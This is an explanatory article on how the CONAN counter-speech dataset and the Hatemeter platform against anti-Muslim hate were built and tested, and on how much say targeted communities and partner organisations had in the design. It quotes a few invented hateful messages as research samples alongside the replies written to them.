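# Designing hate speech detection and counter-speech systems with targeted communities: the CONAN project and what participation changes

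## What does it mean to build a hate speech system with the people it protects?

Hate speech is expression that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as religion, race, gender or sexuality. Two kinds of software deal with it online. A detection program sorts posts into hateful and not hateful, or into finer classes, after training on examples that people have labelled. A counter-speech program helps someone write a reply that opposes a hateful message. Computer scientists and platform companies build most of these systems, and the people the hate speech attacks, called the targeted community, usually see only the finished product.

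One of the earliest exceptions in counter-speech is CONAN, a 2019 collection of hate messages and replies by more than 100 operators from three anti-hate organisations. Operators are trained volunteers or employees who monitor and answer hate online. Knowing at which stages decisions are made in an ordinary project helps in judging how much influence a project like CONAN gives anyone.

### The decisions inside a detector

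In an invented example, a local newspaper reports that a school has appointed a Muslim woman as head teacher, and a reader comments: "Lovely lady, I'm sure, but that makes three headscarves at one school. We all know how this ends." The comment contains no slur or threat, but a Muslim parent may still read it as a claim that Muslims are taking over the school.

Someone first has to define what counts as hate. On a platform, policy staff do this. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's own experts write the rules, train the models and check their performance, while regulators and outside experts give feedback. Academic teams borrow a platform's definition or choose their own, and these definitions vary widely. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) note in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* that free-speech law in the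 United States protects hate speech, while many other countries define it narrowly, as attacks on minorities that incite violence or unrest. The headscarf comment would be allowed under that narrow definition, but it would count as hate under one that covers hints that a group's mere presence is a danger. Annotators who must label it as either religion or gender can record only half of what it is about. Community members who help write the definition can decide whether the comment counts as hate before anyone collects posts.

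Hateful posts are hard to collect because they are rare. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, sampled from all 375 million public tweets of one day in September 2022 and estimated that 0.29% were hateful, on average across eight languages. At that rate, a random sample of 30,000 tweets would contain fewer than 90 hateful ones. Searching for slurs takes much less work, but it misses comments that contain none, like the one about the headscarf. People who receive such comments every week could tell the team which stock phrases to look for and where they turn up.

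People then label the posts, a step called annotation. The project's leaders recruit the annotators and write their instructions. Tonneau and colleagues had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets using Twitter's definition of hate, and they report only moderate agreement at the boundary between hate and non-hate. Suppose that two annotators see a clumsy compliment in the headscarf comment and the third, who wears a headscarf herself, sees hate. If the team keeps only the majority label, the data won't include her judgment. A different mix of annotators or a different rule for handling disagreement could reverse the label.

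Engineers then train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels. Training on the headscarf comment makes the model more likely to classify similar sentences as harmless. The engineers also choose how heavily to penalise a missed attack compared with a false alarm, and an affected group might well choose differently. Large language models change how much each of these steps matters. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company began testing such models by training them on its Community Standards, its rulebook for users. When a model is trained on the rules themselves, their wording has more influence on its output, and so do the people who wrote them.

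To test the model, the team runs it on labelled posts held back from training. The two main measures are precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall, the share of hateful posts that the model flags. Both are calculated as if the labels were correct. If the headscarf comment is labelled harmless, a model that doesn't flag it is scored as correct, and the results won't show the error. Community members can reveal such errors by writing their own test posts and labelling them as they think correct.

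Once the model is in use, it scores every new post. Company staff decide which scores trigger removal, which send a post to a human reviewer and which have no effect. The headscarf comment scores low and stays up. When the head teacher complains about a far cruder message she has received and quotes it, the model flags her post. Tonneau and colleagues found that models do confuse quoting hate with expressing it. A community with a say over thresholds and appeals could help correct both mistakes.

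### How much hate do platforms catch?

Tonneau and colleagues tested open-source classifiers, the commercial scoring service Perspective API and the language model GPT-5.1, and none combined high precision with high recall at any threshold. They struggled most with posts that were rude but didn't attack a protected group. The classifiers still ranked posts usefully, with about half of all hateful tweets falling within the top 3.2% of scores. Out of 100,000 tweets, about 290 are hateful, and a moderator who reads the 3,200 with the highest scores will find about 145 of them, or one in every 22 tweets read. That is far too imprecise for automatic removal, but it works quite well for choosing which tweets human reviewers should read.

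Twitter made little use of that possibility. Five months after posting, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and violent ones were no more likely to be gone than the rest. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to be gone than neutral tweets, but there was no clear difference between hateful and neutral tweets. Tonneau and colleagues attribute this to spending. In their simulation, enough reviewers to prevent 80% of engagement with English-language hate would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue.

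Those tweets date from 2022. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would remove less content. It raised the thresholds of its automated systems, switched some of them off, and began to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations, as it explained that May. Facebook acted on 3.4 million items under its hateful-content policy in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had also rewritten the policy to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, so some of what users might call missed hate is now allowed. In March 2026 the company said it would use fewer outside moderators and rely more on systems built on large language models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

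Meta's published accuracy figures cover only wrongful removals. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average enforcement precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, across all of Meta's rules. Precision doesn't count violating posts that stay up, so a platform could score 100% by removing only one clearly violating post a year.

Evidence on the opposite error, leaving hateful content online, comes mostly from campaigners. Early in 2026, staff at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, anonymously reported 253 hateful or extremist accounts and posts to Instagram. Instagram removed 7% of them, according to ADL's *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub*. A Meta spokesman replied, in JNS's *ADL says that Instagram removed just 7% of extremist content it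 reported*, that over two-thirds were gone before the study came out and that some had not broken Meta's rules. But ADL had by then sent the whole list to Meta directly. The later removals probably happened because ADL is well known, and the 7% is closer to what an ordinary user can expect. Neither figure measures Instagram's recall, because ADL chose the cases.

### Replying instead of removing

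Counter-speech answers a hateful post instead of removing it. Anyone can do this without access to the platform's moderation tools, and it silences nobody, but the post stays up, where its targets can still read it. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024) summarises the most common definition as a non-aggressive response that uses credible evidence, factual arguments and alternative viewpoints. Writers may correct a fact, point out a contradiction, warn of consequences, make a joke or ask a question. Someone might reply to the headscarf comment: "How does it end? My daughter had one of those teachers and it ended with her passing maths."

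A detector takes in a post and returns a label or a score, while a collection of such replies pairs hateful messages with answers, and a program trained on it learns to write answers. The program will not find the headscarf comment among a million others, so somebody has to bring the comment to it. There is also no single right output to test against, because one message allows many good replies, and a reply can oppose the message and still be dreadful. Bonaldi and colleagues reprint an answer to a call for killing Jews that proposes converting them to another religion instead. They also cite research by Mathew and colleagues in which hostile replies were poorly received even by the communities they were meant to defend. The decisions open to a community are therefore different from those in detection: what tone to take, which facts to use, and whether to answer at all.

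Researchers can copy human-written replies to hate speech from social media, which provides plenty of material, but some of it is abusive. They can also pay an anonymous crowd to write replies, but these are often bare denunciations. CONAN used a third method, nichesourcing, which gives the task to a small group with relevant expertise. Bonaldi and colleagues rate nichesourced replies as the most varied and complex, but also the most expensive to collect.

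### Supplying, advising and deciding

Knowing the data well does not give people a say in the project. If an association of Muslim women joined the team behind the detector, its members could supply data by labelling 5,000 comments under the team's definition. They could also advise, if the team showed them the definition and asked for their opinion, but the team could still change nothing. They would share decisions only if the team could not go ahead without their agreement, for instance on the definition or the threshold for removal. Researchers call all three roles "participation". Labelling can take weeks of reading abuse and a veto only an afternoon, so the amount of work members do is a poor guide to their influence.

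In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) compared nine traditions of involving people in design, research and politics, and derived a finer scale with four modes of participation.

| Mode | What participants do | Invented hate speech example |
|---|---|---|
| Consult | State preferences, which the team then interprets | Muslim women rank twenty comments from harmless to hateful in a survey |
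| Include | Discuss options that the team has already drawn up | They debate three draft definitions with the researchers, who then pick one |
| Collaborate | Help to create the options | They draft the definition and the list of labels together with the researchers |
| Own | Shape the process and decide its outcome | Their association decides whether to build a detector, a reply tool or nothing, and sets the terms for the engineers |

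Labelling under somebody else's definition is consultation at most, since the annotator's judgement reaches the system only in a form the team has fixed. A project can also fall into several rows at once. Delgado and colleagues ask separately why a project wants participation, what is open to change, who takes part and in what form, so a team might collaborate on labels but only consult on thresholds. They do not hold that every project should aim for ownership, though only 8 of the 80 AI projects they reviewed involved participants to shape the system's scope and purpose. Applying the scale takes some guesswork. When Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it on counter-speech research in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, they classified four resources as "Consult/Include(?)".

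### Members of a community and organisations that act for it

Who takes part matters as much as how they take part. Researchers often find it easier to approach an organisation than to recruit individuals, and the organisation may bring trained staff and years of experience with abuse. But its staff are not necessarily members of the community it serves. Dinkar and colleagues held focus groups with five British organisations that work against gender-based violence online. They heard from a specialist in financial and online abuse employed by Scottish Women's Aid, which advises victims of domestic abuse. They also heard from young activists at the Compass Centre, a small rural charity, who had survived gender-based violence themselves. A summary that calls all of these participants "stakeholders" hides the difference between hearing from an organisation's staff and hearing from the community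 it serves.

Dinkar and colleagues report that some charities in this field forbid any engagement with perpetrators, so a worker from such a charity who advises against replying may be passing on the charity's policy. Individual members also disagree with each other. The Compass Centre group split over whether a program that posts replies should present itself as male or as having no gender. The ADL test relied on the organisation's expertise. Its staff chose the accounts and judged them against Instagram's rules, which is different from asking Jewish users what they would want removed.

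The same issue applies to CONAN's operators. Someone who answers anti-Muslim messages for an organisation may or may not be Muslim, and may have read thousands of these messages without ever being the target of one.

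## How was CONAN built, and what did the organisations decide?

CONAN came out of Hatemeter, an EU-funded project that ran from February 2018 to January 2020. Its partners wanted a web platform that would find anti-Muslim posts on Twitter and YouTube and suggest replies for the operators answering them. The University of Trento in northern Italy coordinated the project. Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in the same city, built the software. The institute lists the grant under a 2016 EU programme against discrimination and intolerance. Social scientists in Toulouse and Middlesbrough studied anti-Muslim hate in France and Britain.

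Three organisations joined them. The Collectif contre l'islamophobie en France (CCIF) recorded anti-Muslim acts and was the only one of the three devoted to hatred of Muslims. Stop Hate UK supports victims of every kind of hate crime. The Italian section of Amnesty International took part through a task force of volunteers who work on hate speech. All three were formal partners. *Hatemeter*, the project's final report (Di Nicola, Andreatta and Martini, 2020), lists them as co-beneficiaries of the grant alongside the universities, and staff from each organisation helped to write it.

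Four researchers from the institute and the University of Trento made the dataset after finding no existing collection suitable for training a program to write replies. *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) describes how they had the organisations' own people write both the hate speech and the replies.

### Writing the hate and the replies

For each language, the researchers first asked two people who train the organisation's operators to write around 50 short hateful messages typical of what people say against Muslims. Because the trainers invented the messages, they could cover the usual arguments evenly, and the researchers could publish the text freely.

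The researchers also prepared online forms. On some, an operator saw a trainer's message and could write up to five replies. On others, the operator made up both the hate message and the replies. Every form opened with questions about gender, age and education, which operators answered anonymously.

Operators already followed their own organisations' guidelines, which Chung and colleagues found were very similar across all three. Under these guidelines, a reply must not be abusive or spread prejudice. Writers should think beforehand about the effect they want, use credible evidence, and show support for the people under attack. They should be careful with sarcasm, which easily antagonises, and can call on politicians or other influential people for support. The researchers added an instruction that operators should follow their intuition and not think too long, because learning programs need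 many varied examples rather than a few perfect ones.

Each language had three sessions, held on different days at the organisation's premises. Usually about 20 operators sat in one room with computers, listened to a short introduction from a trainer and then wrote for roughly three hours. The researchers chose that length because operators in a pilot session were too tired after three hours to write anything effective.

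One of the English messages is "Every Muslim is a potential terrorist." An operator answered, "Every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, doctor, philanthropist", and asked what the writer's point was. The reply needs no statistics, because it shows that anyone could be called a "potential" anything. An Italian operator answered the claim that Muslims rape "our women" by politely asking whether this meant every adult Muslim man in Italy, and whether the writer had any data. A French operator replied that secularism allows citizens to practise their faith freely and does not rule out the veil.

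At least 111 operators wrote a total of 4,078 replies, averaging about 37 replies and five hours each. Chung and colleagues report an average of about 8 minutes per reply and more than 500 hours in total. At 8 minutes each, the replies would take about 544 hours, and nine three-hour sessions with 20 people each come to 540 hours. The researchers may therefore have calculated the 8 minutes by dividing the session time by the number of replies. If so, the figure includes the introductions and any breaks, and the actual writing was faster.

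### From 4,078 pairs to 15,024

The researchers then hired three non-experts for about 200 hours of work. They reworded each hate message twice and matched both rewordings with the replies to the original, which tripled the number of pairs. They also translated the French and Italian pairs into English. The organisations' trainers checked the new material in their own language.

| | English | French | Italian | Total |
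|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different hate messages, before rewording | 136 | 50 | 62 | 248 |
| Original pairs | 1,288 | 1,719 | 1,071 | 4,078 |
| Pairs added by rewording the hate | 2,576 | 3,438 | 2,142 | 8,156 |
| Pairs added by translation | 2,790 | – | – | 2,790 |
| All pairs | 6,654 | 5,157 | 3,213 | 15,024 |

Nearly three in four of the 15,024 pairs repeat an answer already in the collection, either next to a reworded message or in translation. Guerini reports in *Counter-narratives datasets to fight hate speech*, the CONAN download page, that the team later deleted nine original pairs that fell below its standard. Deleting these and their copies removed 36 pairs and left 14,988.

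The hate messages are much less varied than the replies. The 1,719 French replies answer only 50 messages, and they are so unevenly spread that at least one message must have drawn more than a hundred. Training a program on them would expose it to many ways of answering a few claims. The English set has 136 messages, well above the number the researchers had asked the trainers for, probably because operators working in English more often wrote their own.

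### Sorting replies and messages into types

The three hired workers also labelled every reply by type. Two people independently labelled the replies in each language and then settled their disagreements. The researchers took most of the types from earlier studies of counter-speech on Twitter and YouTube, but added "counter-questions" after noticing that operators often answered with a question.

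Presenting facts was the most common type of reply in all three languages, with 38% of the labels in English, 37% in French and 47% in Italian. Denouncing the message accounted for 13% to 19%, pointing out hypocrisy or contradiction for 10% to 16%, and asking questions for 11% to 16%. Humour accounted for at most 8%, and there were practically no hostile replies. Bonaldi and colleagues point out that paid crowds tend to write bare denunciations, so the operators' training probably made a difference, but nobody tested this by giving the same messages to a crowd.

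To check how consistent the labels were, the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two people agree beyond what chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two annotators would pick the same label for 25% of replies by chance, but actually do so for 66%. Kappa is then (0.66 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.55. CONAN's annotators got that score for reply types before they discussed their differences, on a variant of kappa that allows several labels per text. The researchers call this moderate agreement and attribute it partly to replies that fit more than one type. That is plausible, since more than half of the replies received two labels.

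The annotators also sorted the hate messages by topic, such as terrorism, crime, culture or "Islamisation", and their agreement was very high (kappa = 0.92). Chung and colleagues suggest this is because the trainers had written short, typical messages, as the researchers had asked. Annotators would probably agree much less often about real posts. For example, the comment about three headscarves at one school could be about culture or Islamisation.

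The distribution of topics differs greatly between languages in the researchers' own figures, although they describe it as even. Islamisation made up 36% of the topic labels in Italian and 7% in French. The claim that Muslims oppress women made up 25% in French and 4% in each of the other languages, while rape made up 15% in English and did not appear in French. These may be real national differences, but two trainers per country wrote many of the messages, and their personal choices could have produced the same pattern.

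### Three small tests

Three annotators then judged samples of the data. They first judged whether the reply clearly belonged with the message in 120 pairs. They thought it did in 85% of the original pairs, 74% of pairs with a reworded message and 4% of pairs the researchers had matched at random. Rewording therefore weakened the match, but the sample included only 20 original pairs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

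The next test was the first to use real hate speech. The researchers collected 100 hateful tweets by searching for phrases such as "stop Islam". A simple program compared the words of each tweet with those in the English collection, giving more weight to rare words, and returned the reply from the closest match. The annotators agreed that 18% of these replies were very relevant. When the program could also use the reworded messages, the share rose to 27%. This supports the decision to add rewordings, but almost three quarters of the replies still did not meet that standard. A better program might have found more suitable replies in the same collection.

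The last test, on gender, used 230 pairs written by four men and four women in the same age range. The researchers asked the annotators whether they would definitely use each reply. They said yes to 47% of the replies by writers of their own gender and to 32% of the others. All the writers had worked under the same guidelines, so the result suggests that who writes a reply affects who wants to use it.

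The evidence is weak because it comes from only eight writers and three annotators. If two of the annotators were women and one of the female writers was very good, the figures would show some gender effect even if nobody preferred their own gender. The researchers' statistical test can't rule this out, because it treats every judgement as independent. It would have been at least as interesting to learn whether Muslims prefer replies by other Muslims, but the forms had no question about religion.

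### Why the hate was invented

The researchers decided not to collect the operators' real replies on Twitter, because anyone with the dataset could have searched for the wording of a reply, found the account behind it and attacked the operator.

They also wanted data that would last. Copyright limits usually keep researchers from publishing the text of tweets, so they publish ID numbers instead, which become useless when the tweets are deleted. According to Chung and colleagues, an earlier collection of hateful tweets and replies had lost more than 60% of its pairs in a short time. The researchers could publish invented messages in full, so the data wouldn't disappear.

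Collecting replies through a form made CONAN less realistic, because nobody writes back and operators never had to decide whether a post deserved an answer. Di Nicola and colleagues describe a live exchange in which an operator at Stop Hate UK replied to a Twitter user who had attacked Ilhan Omar, a Muslim member of the US Congress, in connection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. The user sent back a string of angry messages. They contrast such exchanges with the safer work of writing replies in a training or data-gathering session, and recommend support and supervision for staff who reply to users live.

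Much of the abuse that Muslims receive also looks different from the trainers' messages. For Hatemeter, researchers in Toulouse interviewed four Muslim women activists. The women said that anti-Muslim groups mostly share information about a Muslim activist without comment, so that nobody can accuse them of racism. The interviewees also described organised raids on anyone publicly recognisable as a Muslim, even a woman who makes videos about fashion. Muslim women also received death threats, and people published their private photos or home addresses.

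Counter-speech does little to help a woman whose address has been posted online. CONAN covers a narrower kind of hate, public claims about Islam and Muslims, where a reply may at least reach other readers. But its list of topics includes the accusation that Muslims oppress women and omits the abuse of Muslim women. The four activists might well have chosen different topics.

### Who decided what

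Chung and colleagues use the terms "nichesourcing" and "expert-based" data rather than "co-design", and neither term specifies who was in charge. They also don't always say who made a choice, so some entries in this table are based on the reasons they give for it.

| Decision | Who took it, as far as the record shows |
|---|---|
| Topic | The grant already limited the project to anti-Muslim hate; who proposed this is unclear |
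| Hate messages | Trainers wrote them, after the researchers had asked for short and typical ones; operators could add their own |
| Rules for good replies | The organisations |
| Instruction to write fast | The researchers |
| Topic labels | The researchers, using the organisations' guidelines for recognising hate |
| Reply labels | The researchers, using academic lists and one type they had noticed in the operators' replies |
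| Approval of rewordings and translations | Trainers |
| Tests of quality | The researchers |
| Publication and licence | The researchers |

The organisations influenced the tone of the replies more than anything else. The project adopted their rules unchanged, which is probably why almost none of the replies are hostile. This matters a good deal because programs are meant to imitate the collection. The operators also influenced the reply labels without knowing it, since they asked questions so often that the researchers added a reply type.

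The instruction to write fast shows that the researchers' needs came first when the partners' interests differed. The organisations' guidelines ask operators to consider the effect of a reply before they write it, but the researchers asked them not to think too much. The researchers had a good technical reason in 2019, when programs needed thousands of examples to learn a task. But an organisation that wanted material for training new volunteers might have preferred 300 replies that experienced operators had discussed and revised.

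The researchers' aims also determined what happened to the finished collection. Chung's doctoral thesis, *Counter Narrative Generation for Fighting Online Hate Speech* (2022), presents CONAN as an answer to the scarcity of data, which is mainly a problem for people who build counter-speech programs. The licence on Guerini's page allows only research use and forbids redistribution, so it would not permit a mosque to hand out the replies to its own volunteers. None of the four authors worked for the organisations, which appear in the acknowledgements.

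The organisations may have had more influence than this suggests. A conference paper has little room to describe meetings, and other Hatemeter documents show the partners working together more closely. Ferret, Laurent and colleagues (2019) report in *Training module A for academics and research organisations* that academics and activists together chose the hashtags and keywords that the platform monitored. Their manual, which staff from all three organisations reviewed, defines Islamophobia in CCIF's words. Some of these staff may also have commented on CONAN's labels or licence, but nobody recorded it if they did.

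### Were the operators Muslim?

The forms contain nothing about religion, so nobody can tell from the data whether the people who wrote the replies were Muslim. CCIF's operators may have been mostly Muslim and Amnesty's mostly not, but that is a guess based on what the organisations do. The forms do show that people with at least a bachelor's degree wrote 95% of the English replies, and that people in their twenties wrote 74% of them. Men wrote 61% of the French replies, although a quarter of the French topic labels concerned the oppression of women.

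Di Nicola and colleagues explain that a 1978 French law forbids collecting personal data on religious opinions without authorisation from the country's data protection authority, with penalties of up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Chung and colleagues do not say whether this was why they did not ask about religion.

The issue had come up early in the project, at a June 2018 focus group in Middlesbrough with police officers, council staff, researchers and a victim of anti-Muslim hate. Participants asked whether the replies would be written by Muslim organisations or by government-funded think tanks, one of which many Muslim groups distrusted. They considered it essential to include a broad range of Muslims, both Sunni and Shia. CONAN appeared a year later, but it is not known whether the project followed that advice.

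On the scale of Delgado and colleagues, which runs from consulting people to letting them own a project, most operators come under "consult". They did by far the most work, but they did it by filling in forms that other people had designed. The trainers reached "collaborate" when they wrote the hate messages and approved the additions. The organisations went further by setting the standards for replies themselves, but the researchers designed most of CONAN, and there is no sign that the organisations could have changed the labels, the tests or the licence.

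Muslims as a community had less say than the organisations. Apart from any who were operators or trainers, they were only consulted for Hatemeter, through a few interviews and a focus group.

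## Did the tool built on CONAN help the people who used it?

CONAN supplied the replies that the Hatemeter platform suggested to operators. Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021), in *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, tested the platform with the three organisations and report that suggestions halved the time needed to write a reply. The operators liked the platform, and it probably saved them some time, but the trial can't show how much.

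### Finding posts by keyword

The platform searched Twitter for hashtags and keywords such as #StopIslam. Chung and colleagues report about 20 terms per language. Di Nicola and colleagues count 18 in French, 30 in Italian and 43 in English, leaving out ambiguous hashtags such as #Jihad.

Operators could read the newest tweets containing a term, see which other hashtags people used with it, or look back over a ten-day period. A graph marked the days when use of a term rose more than one standard deviation above its average. In Italy, for example, #StopIslam peaked in December 2018, after a terrorist attack in Strasbourg killed the Italian journalist Antonio Megalizzi. A view called "Hate speakers" ranked the accounts with the most connections to others using the same term.

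Between October 2018 and May 2019 the platform collected about 3.1 million tweets, replies and retweets. Chung and colleagues label these "Islamophobic messages", but no program checked whether they were hateful. The French search terms included #Musulmans ("Muslims") and #Islamophobie, which activists use to denounce discrimination, as Di Nicola and colleagues point out. #Islamophobie peaked on the day of the attacks on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, when many people using it were probably expressing horror. An activist who used the hashtag often could have appeared among the "Hate speakers".

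The search also missed every attack that contained none of the listed terms, such as the comment about three headscarves at one school.

### Finding a reply by comparing words

A button next to each tweet opened the suggestion tool, and operators could also paste in text from elsewhere. The tool returned four replies from CONAN, or five in the final version. Operators could edit one of them or write their own, but they had to copy the result to Twitter themselves. Ferret and colleagues explain that posting directly would have meant linking the platform to the operators' Twitter accounts. Operators often use fake accounts to protect themselves, so the researchers didn't want to store that information.

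The tool chose replies using tf-idf, a method from the 1970s that gives more weight to rare words than to common ones. In its standard form, the weight of a word in a text is:

weight = tf × log(N / n)

Here tf is the number of times the word appears in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection, and n is the number of texts that contain the word. A word that appears in almost every text has a weight close to zero.

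Each text then becomes a list of weights, one for every word in the collection's vocabulary. The tool compares two such lists, A and B, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The program multiplies the two weights for each word, adds up the results, and divides the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The resulting similarity is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

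Suppose the collection has 1,000 texts. "Muslim" appears in 500 of them, "invasion" in 10, and "Europe", "stop" and "terrorist" in 100 each. With logarithms to base 10, "Muslim" has a weight of 0.3, "invasion" 2, and the other three words 1 each. Words such as "the" and "every" are so common that we can ignore them. An operator enters "A Muslim invasion of Europe", and the tool compares it with two stored messages:

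| Stored message | Shared words | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop the Muslim invasion" | Muslim, invasion | (0.3 × 0.3 + 2 × 2) / (2.26 × 2.26) = 0.80 |
| "Every Muslim in Europe is a terrorist" | Muslim, Europe | (0.3 × 0.3 + 1 × 1) / (2.26 × 1.45) = 0.33 |

Each stored message shares two words with the operator's text, but "invasion" is much rarer than "Europe", so the tool would suggest replies to the first message. The real tool compared the operator's text with each stored message combined with its reply, but the calculation is the same.

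Chung and colleagues preferred this method to a program that writes new text. They thought such programs still produced too many dull or badly written replies, and CONAN was too small to train one properly. With tf-idf, an operator had written every suggestion, even if someone had since translated it.

Matching words is a crude way to match meanings. "They are swarming over our borders" makes much the same claim as "Stop the Muslim invasion" but shares no important words with it. In an example from Di Nicola and colleagues, the tool found the right subject but covered only part of it. An Italian tweet demanded an end to the "African and Islamic invasion" and said that "they must stay in Africa". Two of the tool's four suggested replies said that Muslims are only 4% or "less than 5%" of Italy's population. The other two asked what the writer meant by an invasion and where the idea came from.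 None defended Africans, because the operators had written CONAN's replies to answer attacks on Muslims.

### What operators thought of it

The trial involved 112 operators: 19 from Stop Hate UK, 42 from CCIF and 51 from Amnesty's Italian section. Each organisation held one day without the suggestion tool and one with it, and each operator was assigned to one of the two versions. After an introduction, operators did exercises, such as studying how a hashtag's use had changed over time, and filled in questionnaires. Those with the suggestion tool also used it to answer tweets.

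Chung and colleagues report that 62 operators had suggestions and 50 did not, but these numbers are probably swapped. Their results include satisfaction scores from 55 people without suggestions, more than the 50 reported in that group. Di Nicola and colleagues also report that 50 people tested the platform on the trial days of its second round, and that the researchers discarded two of their questionnaires as inconsistent. Chung and colleagues discarded the same number from the group with suggestions. If that group was the 50 people from the second round, the two groups may have taken part months apart and used different versions of the platform.

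| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| **User experience (−3 to 3)** | | |
| Attractiveness | 1.62 | 1.74 |
| Ease of learning | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| Efficiency | 1.31 | 1.47 |
| Feeling in control | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Stimulation | 1.58 | 1.81 |
| Novelty | 1.27 | 1.75 |
| **Satisfaction (0 to 10)** | | |
| Monitoring hate | 7.33 | 7.48 |
| Analysing hate | 6.84 | 7.29 |
| Supporting NGOs against Islamophobia | 7.33 | 7.46 |
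| Ease of use | 7.51 | 7.35 |
| Look | 7.51 | 7.60 |
| Suggestion tool | – | 6.85 |

Both groups liked the platform, rating it above 0.8, which counts as positive on the user-experience scale. The suggestions made little difference to the scores. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, chance could easily have produced every difference except the one for novelty, and novelty fades with use. Some operators thought the suggestion tool could be a game changer, especially for beginners, but its average satisfaction score was the lowest of anything its users rated.

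A few weeks later, ten operators from the group without suggestions tried the platform with suggestions. Their scores were mostly higher still, but ten people is a very small sample, and they already knew how to use the platform.

### Did suggestions halve the writing time?

Operators saved 999 edited suggestions and 335 new replies. Chung and colleagues conclude that the tool was about 75% accurate, since three in four saved replies began as a suggestion. But the researchers had asked operators to use the tool, and operators could choose the best of four suggestions. The CONAN paper's earlier test on real tweets used only the single best match for each tweet, and annotators found at most 27% of those replies very relevant.

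The times, in minutes per reply, were as follows:

| | UK | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Editing a suggestion | 4.95 | 2.13 | 4.30 |
| Writing a new reply after seeing suggestions | 4.21 | 3.62 | 4.98 |

The 8-minute figure came from a separate writing session in each country, not from the trial's comparison group. The researchers divided the total time by the number of replies. For operators with suggestions, they used the platform's activity logs. These two methods can give different results for the same work. Suppose an operator writes ten replies in an hour, spending four minutes writing each one and the other 20 minutes choosing messages and resting. A log that records only the writing would show four minutes per reply, while dividing the hour by ten gives six.

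The figure is also exactly 8 in all three countries, which is odd when the times with suggestions vary so much. The sessions that produced CONAN had the same average. Di Nicola and colleagues call the halving a "rough estimate", but in the next sentence they treat it as a key indicator of the platform's effectiveness.

New replies took about half of the 8 minutes too, even though the operators who wrote them had rejected the suggested text. Chung and colleagues think that reading the suggestions gave operators ideas and arguments, so they spent less time searching for information. To support this, they measured how heavily operators edited the suggestions:

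edit rate = number of edits / number of words in the final reply

An edit means inserting, deleting, replacing or moving a word or phrase. The average was above 0.4 edits per word in every language, or more than 8 edits in a 20-word reply. Research on machine translation suggests that at this level, correcting a text takes about as much work as writing a new one. A shorter version of the paper, Chung (2021), leaves out this analysis and concludes that suggestions could be used after "small adaptation".

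The researchers had told operators to paraphrase the suggestions so that the replies would vary, so the heavy editing doesn't prove that the suggestions were poor. The suggestions may have saved time by providing ideas, but the 8-minute figure may also be too high, which would make both edited and new replies seem to save more time than they did. Both explanations are probably partly right. Four relevant arguments very likely help a volunteer who would otherwise start from nothing, but the time saved could be well below half.

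A better trial would give operators the same tweets with and without suggestions and time both sets of replies the same way. Other operators could rate the replies without knowing which had been written with suggestions. Chung and colleagues report no such ratings, so the faster replies may have been worse. They also hoped the tool would ease the strain of dealing with hate for hours, but their questionnaires did not ask about strain. They did not measure effects on people who posted hate or on Muslims who read the replies, which would have required a field experiment.

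### How the organisations used the platform

Di Nicola and colleagues recorded 953 visits to the platform between January and mid-September 2019. That is fewer than four a day across three countries, including visits by school pupils at training events. The platform was probably not yet part of daily work for most of the 112 operators.

The organisations found uses for the tool, though often more for monitoring than for replies. Stop Hate UK's operators used it to find and report anti-Muslim accounts, and Twitter suspended some of them and removed some posts. The organisation also found it helpful for training new staff and volunteers. When one of its operators replied to a tweet found through the tool, the person who posted it blocked the operator within 20 minutes.

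CCIF used the platform to collect evidence, such as tweets that invoked *laïcité*, the French principle of secularism, to attack Muslims. CCIF hoped that such data would give its work more authority. Amnesty's Italian section used the platform alongside other tools in a project where more than 180 activists assessed 100,000 pieces of online content.

CCIF also looked forward to ready-made replies that would save activists from repeating themselves. But experts the British team had interviewed for Hatemeter advised against scripted replies. They said internet users notice the pattern, take the account for a bot and block it. The instruction to paraphrase reduced this risk, but paraphrasing took some of the time that ready-made replies might have saved.

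### What operators asked for

The researchers accepted some of the operators' requests. Operators wanted to see individual tweets as well as overall trends, so the researchers added a list of recent tweets. Operators also asked for more sources than Twitter, and the researchers added YouTube to the final version but did not test it in the pilots. The new page searched for videos by keyword and displayed comments that another program had scored as strongly negative, which may include angry replies to racists.

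The tool did not cover Facebook or Instagram because they did not give researchers the necessary access to their data. Chung and colleagues add that Twitter was a good choice because it removed only 43.5% of the hateful messages that users reported, compared with an average of 71.7% on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. But experts interviewed in Italy had named Facebook as one of the worst networks for anti-Muslim hate. Operators could paste a Facebook post into the suggestion tool, but they had to find the post themselves.

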